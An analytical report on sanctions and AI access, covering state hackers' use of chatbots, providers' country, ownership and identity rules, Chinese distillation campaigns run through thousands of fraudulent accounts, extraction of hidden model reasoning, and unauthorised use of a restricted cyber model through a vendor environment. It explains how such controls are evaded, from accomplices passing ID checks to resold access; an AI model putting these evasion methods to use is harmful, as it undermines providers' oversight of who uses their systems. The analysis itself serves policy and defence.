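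Sanctions on particular people and organisations prohibit much of the business with Russia that broader rules still allow. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat model, has been under full US blocking sanctions since April 2022, so an American company cannot sell it any chatbot subscription. The same is true of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which has been on the sanctions list since 2016. The law is therefore about as strict for Russia's state hackers as for North Korea's, but a provider may have to find the Russian hackers among Russian customers it can lawfully serve.

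### What Iranian and Russian hackers do with AI

Iranian and Russian hackers have used American models despite sanctions. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used OpenAI's models to write phishing messages, get help with code and research ways to avoid detection. A group from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had used them to research satellite communications and radar, which have obvious uses in the war in Ukraine. OpenAI closed both groups' accounts.

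Later that year, OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, another group linked to the Guards, had asked ChatGPT about industrial control devices and their default passwords. The group had earlier attacked such devices at American water utilities. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT's answers gave the hackers little they could not have found elsewhere, though the company has an interest in that conclusion. Google wrote in January 2025 that, among the state hackers it tracked, Iranian groups used its Gemini model most, and that it had seen few Russian users. The Russians may have used AI less, used other companies' models, or hidden better.

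In a more unusual Russian case, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware in July 2025 that used a language model to write some of its commands during the attack. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the same GRU group. The model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which the malware reached through the American company Hugging Face. Export controls on American models would have been irrelevant because Qwen is Chinese. But sanctions law applied to Hugging Face, which could have cut off the malware by revoking its access keys. Hugging Face could not have done this if the attackers had run the model on their own machine.

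### Enforcement after Russia's veto

For nearly 15 years, a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024, Russia vetoed renewing the panel's mandate, and the panel stopped work at the end of April. The sanctions remain binding, because repealing them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. But Resolution 2397 still assigns the panel work that nobody at the UN now does, such as monitoring states' compliance with limits on oil sales.

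The MSMT, the eleven-country team that followed the panel, has done part of this work since October 2024. Its members, which include the United States, South Korea, Japan and several European states, supply the information it uses to monitor violations of Security Council sanctions and publish reports. In its October 2025 report, the MSMT found that nearly all of North Korea's hacking, money laundering and IT work serves organisations that the UN has sanctioned over weapons programmes, according to *North Korea’s Cybercrime Threat Is Growing in Both Size and Sophistication* (2025) by FDD, a Washington research institute. The MSMT is not a UN team, although FDD calls it one. It cannot oblige a government to answer its questions, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

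China and Russia's absence from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) matters because much of the evidence is in those two countries. UN Security Council Resolution 2397 required every state to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, yet the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) cites a US Treasury warning about thousands of North Korean IT workers, mainly in China and Russia. The MSMT can report on these workers but has no power to make any country send them home.

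It is difficult to measure how much the panel's disappearance has weakened the sanctions. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, cites a human rights group that counted 1,929 North Korean vessels at the country's ports in 2023 and 3,079 in 2024. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) connects the increase with the veto. But North Korea also began reopening its borders in 2023 after the pandemic, so trade would probably have recovered even with the panel still at work.

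Governments that want to enforce the sanctions often start with the money. In November 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned eight people, a North Korean bank and a North Korean IT company for helping to handle the proceeds of cryptocurrency thefts and IT workers' wages. A bank has to use other banks, which have business of their own to protect. Investigators have much less to seize when someone buys an AI account with a stolen identity.

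### The gaming cards

The best-known report of North Korea getting round the hardware ban comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank. It found that since the late 1990s North Korean researchers had been developing AI to recognise faces, track several objects at once, synthesise speech and analyse accents. Their programs were designed to run with little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025).

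Press reports concentrated on the hardware. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* identifies the card as a GeForce RTX 2700, which Nvidia has never sold. ISW lists the hardware in INSS's findings as the GeForce RTX 2070, Nvidia's Tesla P100 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, so "2700" is probably a typo for "2070". The RTX 2070 is a gaming card from 2018, the P100 is a data-centre processor from 2016, and the Snapdragon 820 is a phone chip of about the same age as the P100.

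The RTX 2070 can perform about 60 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. Its TPP is therefore about 60 × 16, or 960, roughly a sixteenth of an H100's. Reaching the threshold in the November rule would take 12,500 of these cards. The AI chip rules don't require a licence to sell one in Shanghai or Dubai. Exporting the card to North Korea is banned only because almost all exports to the country are.

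Some accounts also claim that these cards helped steal cryptocurrency. OECD's *North Korea Uses Banned AI Hardware to Boost Crypto Theft*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, links them to $172.5 million of thefts in November 2025. The figure seems to come from Patrick's article, where it is the total for all cryptocurrency hacks that month, most of it lost through flaws in code. Neither account shows that a North Korean graphics card had any part in a theft. INSS expects North Korea to use the technology to sort stolen data and automate phishing. That is plausible, but face recognition research is weak evidence for it.

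North Korea may have better hardware by now. According to Daily NK, state agencies that oversee hackers and military research were ordering top-end graphics cards in January 2026, sometimes despite prices of tens of thousands of dollars each. North Korean trading companies in China smuggle the goods over the border with the state's approval. The article relies on one unnamed source in China and does not identify the card models. If it is right, the embargo makes each card expensive and slow to get, but agencies funded by billion-dollar thefts can bear the expense and the delay.

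Training a large model in North Korea would still be difficult. In a 2025 study of the country's AI strategy, Yoon Hun-hee, a researcher at the Korea Institute for National Unification, writes that the closed network gives developers little data, electricity is a problem, and hardware is limited. Sanctions are only partly responsible, since the regime itself closed the network. Hyuk Kim warns in *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) that isolation and secrecy make it extremely hard for outsiders to assess the country's abilities.

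Renting computing power abroad would get round some of these obstacles. Kim recommends that cloud companies vet their customers more carefully and that organisers of scientific conferences watch for collaborations that help North Korea's military, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*. For American companies, this vetting would mean recognising North Korean customers, whom they are already forbidden to serve.

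### Should AI access be its own sanctions category?

The Recorded Future essay that compared AI's value to North Korea with a modest productivity gain also proposed a change in sanctions policy. It argues that the MSMT documents North Korea's cybercrime thoroughly but has not named access to AI capability as "a sanctions-relevant category". The essay says that export controls have covered semiconductors and missile technology for decades and that AI is the obvious next step.

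US sanctions law already covers AI services to the North Korean state, so the comparison with export controls is misleading for the United States. Executive Order 13722 bans every service to that state, and a separate ban on AI services would add nothing. The Treasury can already sanction a Chinese reseller that supplies North Korean hackers with chatbot accounts, because those accounts count as technological support for a blocked government.

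The proposal could add more outside the United States. Resolution 2397's machinery ban does not cover services, and Russia or China would probably veto a new resolution that did. But existing sanctions may already cover some services. Since 2006, the Security Council has required states to ensure that nobody makes "economic resources" available to the North Korean organisations it lists. In 2016 it defined economic resources as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. The list includes the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency behind much of the country's hacking. A rented server that the bureau's hackers use to steal cryptocurrency arguably fits the definition, and perhaps a chatbot account does too.

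Governments could reject this reading. The Security Council was probably thinking of things that can be sold or exchanged, such as ships and property, and a chatbot subscription can't be traded for missile parts. But the MSMT's members could adopt the reading in their own law without the Council's approval. A Japanese or German cloud company would then know that it must look for these customers, even if it has no business in the United States.

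The more useful change may be for the MSMT to ask every AI company for the same information about North Korean accounts: how many it closed, which models the users wanted, what they asked for and how they paid. The companies now publish their findings separately, at different times and under different names for the same groups. The MSMT could compare the records with the thefts it already tracks. If the users of accounts that one company closed in May had asked about the wallet software of an exchange that was robbed in July, investigators would have evidence of AI's role in the theft. They largely lack such evidence today. Payment records might also lead them to the brokers who sell accounts and identities, whom the Treasury can sanction.

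This kind of monitoring would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. It would also depend on companies volunteering information that could hurt them. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know it was serving a sanctioned customer, so an AI company that reports 200 North Korean accounts may be admitting to 200 violations. OFAC is more lenient with companies that report their own violations, but a new category that drew more attention to such violations could still make company lawyers less willing to approve publication. Governments could reduce this risk by promising not to penalise a company for accounts it found through reasonable checks, closed and reported.

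AI capability is also hard to define. The term could mean a specialised hacking agent or the writing assistant in an email program, which is adequate for a phishing message. A narrow definition would leave out the cheap tools that North Korean hackers are known to use, while a broad one would give companies more reason to refuse anyone who might be connected with a sanctioned country. For North Korea, few innocent users would suffer, but companies might become suspicious of accounts held by Koreans in China and Japan. If governments copied the category for Iran, it could undo much of what General License D-2 was meant to achieve.

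The MSMT could avoid most of these difficulties by investigating AI access rather than seeking a new ban on it. Its members would only have to agree on a list of questions for companies, not on a legal definition. China's AI companies would not have to answer, though, and they publish some of the models that North Korean hackers are most likely to download.

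## AI companies' own bans: location, ownership and identity

American AI companies must work out for themselves which customers sanctions law forbids them to serve. They also turn away many customers they could legally serve. For example, no general US ban stops Anthropic from selling chatbot subscriptions to a Chinese supermarket chain, but Anthropic refuses under its own terms.

Anthropic decides who may use its Claude models based on where a customer is, who owns it and, in some cases, who holds the account. It then monitors what the account does.

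### Supported countries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer their models only in listed countries, which do not include mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A student in Shanghai who tries to sign up with her own name and a Chinese phone number will not get an account.

A list of supported countries does not stop a Chinese company from buying through its office in Singapore, which is on the list. It also fails when someone in a supported country resells access, because the provider sees only the reseller. And a list applies only to the seller that adopts it. In 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their access, but Microsoft, which sold the same models through its cloud service, said nothing had changed for its customers there.

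### Ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic tried to stop companies from unsupported countries from using Claude through offices elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a country where Claude is unavailable, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and that no major American AI company had made such a rule before.

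If a company in Shenzhen owns 80 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 70 per cent of a Dublin software firm, the Shenzhen company indirectly owns 56 per cent of the Dublin firm (0.8 × 0.7). The Dublin firm therefore may not use Claude, even if all its staff are Irish.

If the Shenzhen company owned only 60 per cent of the holding company, its indirect share of the Dublin firm would fall to 42 per cent. But it could still choose the holding company's board and, through that board, run the Dublin firm. OFAC follows the majority stake from one company to the next, so it would treat the Dublin firm as owned by the Shenzhen company. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for calculating indirect ownership, but it lists majority ownership as just one example of control, so Anthropic could refuse the firm whichever method it used.

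A British company in which a Chinese investor holds 30 per cent would normally pass Anthropic's ownership test. A London start-up wholly owned by a Chinese citizen would seem to pass too, because the test counts only shares held by companies. A joint venture split in half falls short of the "more than 50%" threshold, so to exclude it Anthropic would have to argue that the Chinese partner controls it.

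The test works best against large groups whose subsidiaries are easy to look up. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. A subsidiary of such a group wants a contract, invoices and technical support, and it can hardly get them without identifying itself to its supplier. A small private company can more easily hide its owners if it is based where company registers disclose little about ownership.

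### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove who they were. It said the checks would apply in a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. An individual shows a passport or other physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, as Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents.

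OpenAI also uses Persona to check the ages of ChatGPT users. In 2025 it began asking some organisations for a government ID before letting them use its most advanced models through its API, the interface for software developers.

Most Claude users may never face a check. Anthropic may check users when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine review. It can also do so when there are signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and it bans accounts that fail.

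This check should stop someone who has only an invented name. It also hinders a reseller with hundreds of accounts, who now needs a real document and a matching face for each account that Anthropic challenges. But it can't stop an operator whose accomplice completes the check for him, and North Korea's IT workers already rely on accomplices to look after their laptops. The check shows who was in front of the camera, which may not be the person who uses the account afterwards. It also doesn't establish who owns an organisation, because a registration number doesn't identify the shareholders.

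### Monitoring and closure

Companies can still catch people who pass these checks by watching how they use the model. Anthropic looks for irregular activity, runs classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) to spot attempts to copy its models, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation so it can close them together. Suspicious patterns include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum usage, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

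Closing an account only helps if it happens soon enough. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in an unsupported region had been using Claude for several weeks in work on bird flu. Its biological safeguards had kept the researcher on older, weaker models, which Anthropic judged had given mostly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger Claude model, to draft a grant application for a state-linked laboratory's research on poxviruses. The work took about an hour and was finished before the account was closed.

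Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An enforcement team therefore has to find the few dangerous projects among many that would be harmless if their authors lived elsewhere.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest known breaches of these bans involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

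On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In September, Anthropic reported further activity by seven companies and gave totals for five:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
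| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. The activity probably grew, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it, and the periods differ too much for a proper comparison. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The later Alibaba total probably includes some of those exchanges.

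When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic gave no total for two of the companies. One of them, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which it could have done without an account of its own.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of their own models. One of those customers was an IT operator handling data from an agency of Russia's Ministry of Defence, who apparently thought he was using DeepSeek. Anthropic could not have checked his location, employer or identity, because he did not appear in its systems as a customer.

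OpenAI has reported a smaller campaign. In July it logged 16,000 requests in which more than 4,000 users tried to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said people associated with China-based Moonshot AI were at the core of the effort, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were connected. OpenAI did not say how many attempts had worked. Google has made similar complaints, and in February, according to the legal publication Lawfare, all three companies said that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns.

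### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It also says that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. For Moonshot, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's product schedule. Such evidence is much better than guessing from the style of the prompts, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation.

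The US government supports much of it. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory is careless in places. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have helped to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates would still be wrong. The models that Moonshot supposedly distilled include one of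 OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download. These errors are a reason to distrust the advisory's stronger claim about the "core" of Chinese strategy. They don't show that the campaigns were invented, because the account records are separate evidence.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed. Anthropic argues that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to treat it as evidence that export controls have failed. That could be true, but Anthropic supports those controls and benefits from the explanation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for large amounts of computing power.

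### Replies and reprisals

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Moonshot later told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The Chinese government responded to the September advisory a day later. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The double-standard complaint has some force against Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. But it does not rebut the charge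 that the Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Distillation itself is not illegal, which makes the legal position awkward for Washington. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in cases of theft but promised nothing specific. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over covert, industrial-scale distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had listed nobody on those grounds by mid-October. In November it blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary, but as part of the Megaspeed chip case.

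OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo in February accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on OpenAI's investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Anthropic complained about Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren before a hearing on AI.

The agencies advised the companies to strengthen identity checks, monitor use more closely and share more information with each other. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A provider could do this without proving who is behind an account, but if its suspicion were wrong, a legitimate paying customer would get worse answers.

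Companies can also make their models harder for any user to copy. Claude, for example, now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Outside attackers may think of methods that the test did not include.

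Some evidence suggests that these measures hurt. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its flagship model, GLM-5.5. A source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards would mainly affect updates between flagship models, because developers use distilled data to refine existing models. Z.ai still released one of those updates, GLM-5.4, in November. The safeguards may have slowed the company, but one anonymous source and one late model aren't enough to show by how much.

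### Thousands of accounts or only one

A company that wants to distil a model needs an enormous number of answers. Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily reach. At that rate, a single account would have needed about 3,000 years to collect the 28.8 million exchanges. Such a company therefore has to use many accounts at once, and these tend to share payment methods, timing or subject matter. Anthropic can use those similarities to link the accounts, even if each looks ordinary alone.

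The ownership rule prevents Alibaba from openly buying the same access through a foreign subsidiary, which would be cheaper and more reliable than a shifting supply of fraudulent accounts. It also lets Anthropic close every account it traces to Alibaba without working out what each request was for. The rule does not uncover the accounts, though. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies had been in place for months before Alibaba's campaign, and Anthropic still had to find the campaign by monitoring.

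A North Korean operator under a false name may need only one account and a few dozen messages a day. He signs up as an individual, so he has no shareholders to check against a 50 per cent ownership threshold. His account need not resemble anyone else's. If the provider closes it, he has to replace one account rather than thousands, and he keeps what he has already learned.

An AI company may need an outsider's help to identify a threat actor among its users. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts potentially linked to two North Korean groups, one of them Kimsuky, after a tip from an industry partner. The users had asked for help with hacking tools and phishing. OpenAI judged that its models had either refused or given the users nothing new.

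### Objections to the bans

An executive estimated that the ownership rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder, and accepted that some of the business would go to competitors. Anthropic says the security problem justifies the loss. But if competitors serve the same customers, the ban mainly changes which American model they use. Similarly, when the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy its hacking skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. A company acting alone can protect its newest model this way, but it can't keep Chinese developers away from American AI in general.

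The bans also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A programmer at the Dublin firm loses access to Claude at work because of a shareholder she may never have heard of. Identity checks require users to submit sensitive documents, and ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates worry about AI platforms collecting the identities of millions of people. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum data needed, does not train models on it and lets users appeal against bans. It has not said what share of users it checks.

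Stricter monitoring would affect many more innocent users. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to North Korean operators, and its detector finds 90 per cent of the operators' accounts but wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. It would flag 900 operators' accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. If the provider closed every flagged account, more than 99 per cent of the closures would be mistakes. Asking flagged users for identification is much fairer than banning them at once, but it will still let through operators who have a willing accomplice and may shut out honest users whose passports have expired.

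The third objection is that private companies are making foreign policy. Anthropic says it wants powerful AI to advance "democratic interests", and argues that Chinese companies are a security risk because their government can force them to share data and work with its intelligence services. OpenAI adds that a distilled model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. These are serious reasons to refuse a large AI developer and weaker ones to refuse a Chinese-owned furniture shop in Milan that wants help with its invoices, but Anthropic's rule applies to both.

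Anthropic is free to choose its customers, and the US government has encouraged AI companies to be more suspicious of them. But a company that needs an export licence can ask BIS to consider its case, while the furniture shop would have to appeal to Anthropic, which made the rule. The shop would probably buy from a competitor instead.

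## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release and the people who got in

Anthropic normally accepts any customer it has no reason to refuse, but it limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. A few outsiders were nonetheless using the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it.

### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its skill with code makes it good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws attackers can use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could outdo all but the most skilled people at both. In a few weeks, it found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting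 to it.

This ability could help a bank repair its systems or help a thief rob it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain important software. In Toner's terms, Anthropic was trying to use the adaptation buffer.

Project Glasswing, the programme for these organisations, began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and test their systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and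 $125 per million it produced. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned, where they could.

By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

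### The unauthorised access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They got in through the environment of an Anthropic vendor, apparently with the help of a member who worked for a contractor.

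The group used the model for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The evidence about how the group used the model is weaker, because it comes from an unnamed source and Anthropic has not published the records that could confirm it.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Next Web both report that the company had found no sign that the activity extended beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation or said what it changed afterwards.

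The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). "Leaked" is misleading, since the group used the hosted model and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied its weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut the group off. But the model had found thousands of flaws in a few weeks. With two weeks of access, a hostile group could have found many unpatched flaws and kept a list of them after losing access, although a contractor's account might not have allowed use on that scale.

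If the group did stick to harmless tasks, it may have been harder to catch, because a program that looks for malicious requests isn't designed to flag harmless ones. To notice this group, Anthropic or its vendor would have had to check whether the requests related to the contractor's job.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He may be right about the general risk, but these users got access through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have stopped them. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. Nobody has shown that North Korea, China or any other state played a part in the incident.

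### Three routes to valid access

On the published evidence, the Mythos case was misuse by a real contractor. Such a person has a real name and job, and probably a clean record, so identity and background checks will usually find nothing wrong. A background check might still catch someone with a history of selling secrets. Otherwise, the employer has to monitor and limit the contractor's access, and withdraw it when the contract ends.

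An outsider can also get hired under a false identity. To prevent this, the employer needs to establish that the person in the interview is the person on the passport, and that the same person does the work afterwards. If the applicant has stolen someone's identity, a background check can falsely reassure the employer because it covers the victim's clean record. Meeting new staff in person and repeating identity checks during their employment would be more useful.

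The third route is **compromise of a supplier**, in which an attacker takes over an authorized user's computer or account. That user is innocent and would pass any personal check, so the customer has to vet the supplier's security instead. The customer can require logins that don't work on a fake website, access keys that expire quickly, and limits on where the supplier's computers may send data.

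North Korea is best placed to use false hiring, because its IT worker scheme already supplies the applicants, false papers and accomplices. It has also compromised a supplier, Safe{Wallet}, to rob Bybit. It could misuse a real contractor's access, but it would have to bribe, deceive or threaten someone, which takes more than sending out more job applications.

Someone hired under a false identity at a Glasswing partner wouldn't necessarily get access to Mythos. If the company hired him to write billing software, someone would still have to give him access to the model. But he would be inside the company's network and could try to take over the account of a colleague who had access.

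### How Anthropic now vets security users

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing members into it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. All of them include Mythos models and relax the safeguards that would otherwise block security work, to different degrees:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
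|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

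Glasswing members go into Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Several of the conditions affect contractors. An outside firm that tests an organisation's systems should apply in its own name. In the two upper tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval, and under the managed-service option the clients never send requests to the model themselves.

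Organisations in the upper tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks, use phishing-resistant logins, work on devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic. These measures address fraudulent job applicants and compromised suppliers, but an employer deceived by such an applicant would still attest to its background checks in good faith.

An in-house testing team applying for Red Team Access must show evidence of its security programme and its members' skill. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and proof of recent work. A state that lets its hackers pursue one company for months could wait a year for a front company's registration to qualify. Finding two certified testers would be harder, and their names would give investigators a lead.

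Defense Access is easier to get. An individual has to pass Anthropic's usual identity check and describe their security work, but doesn't need a background check, so an impostor with a willing accomplice would have the best chance here. Anthropic limits the damage by excluding exploit writing from the tier. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

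### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began vetting security users two months before Glasswing, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In August, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers.

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says Daybreak Red also covers offensive work. Red members can use the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber to confirm that exploits work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says the Blue tier removes the system-level cyber guardrails from the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI describes the tier slightly differently, promising "reduced refusals".

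OpenAI decides who gets in by considering the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor favours a company that maintains widely used software over one that only wants to protect itself, much as Anthropic's choice of partners did. OpenAI's earlier terms for trusted access also barred customers from sharing that access with their own clients or other outside users.

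OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, which it judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own. At first it released the model only to vetted Daybreak participants, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access for the most advanced cyber work first, then extend that access through Daybreak Blue.

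The public version of Astra has standard safeguards. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, but public users can still ask it to review code, plan defences or fix a flaw. Simulated attacks and exploit development require trusted access. OpenAI's table of access levels lists four models that refuse Blue members less often. Astra is not one of them, so it may refuse some requests even from vetted defenders.

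OpenAI offers a strong general model to the public and reserves some of its functions for users it has vetted. Anthropic does much the same with Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model. In both systems, an intruder can obtain a vetted user's access or try to get around the public model's safeguards.

### Claude Fable 5 and the order on foreign nationals

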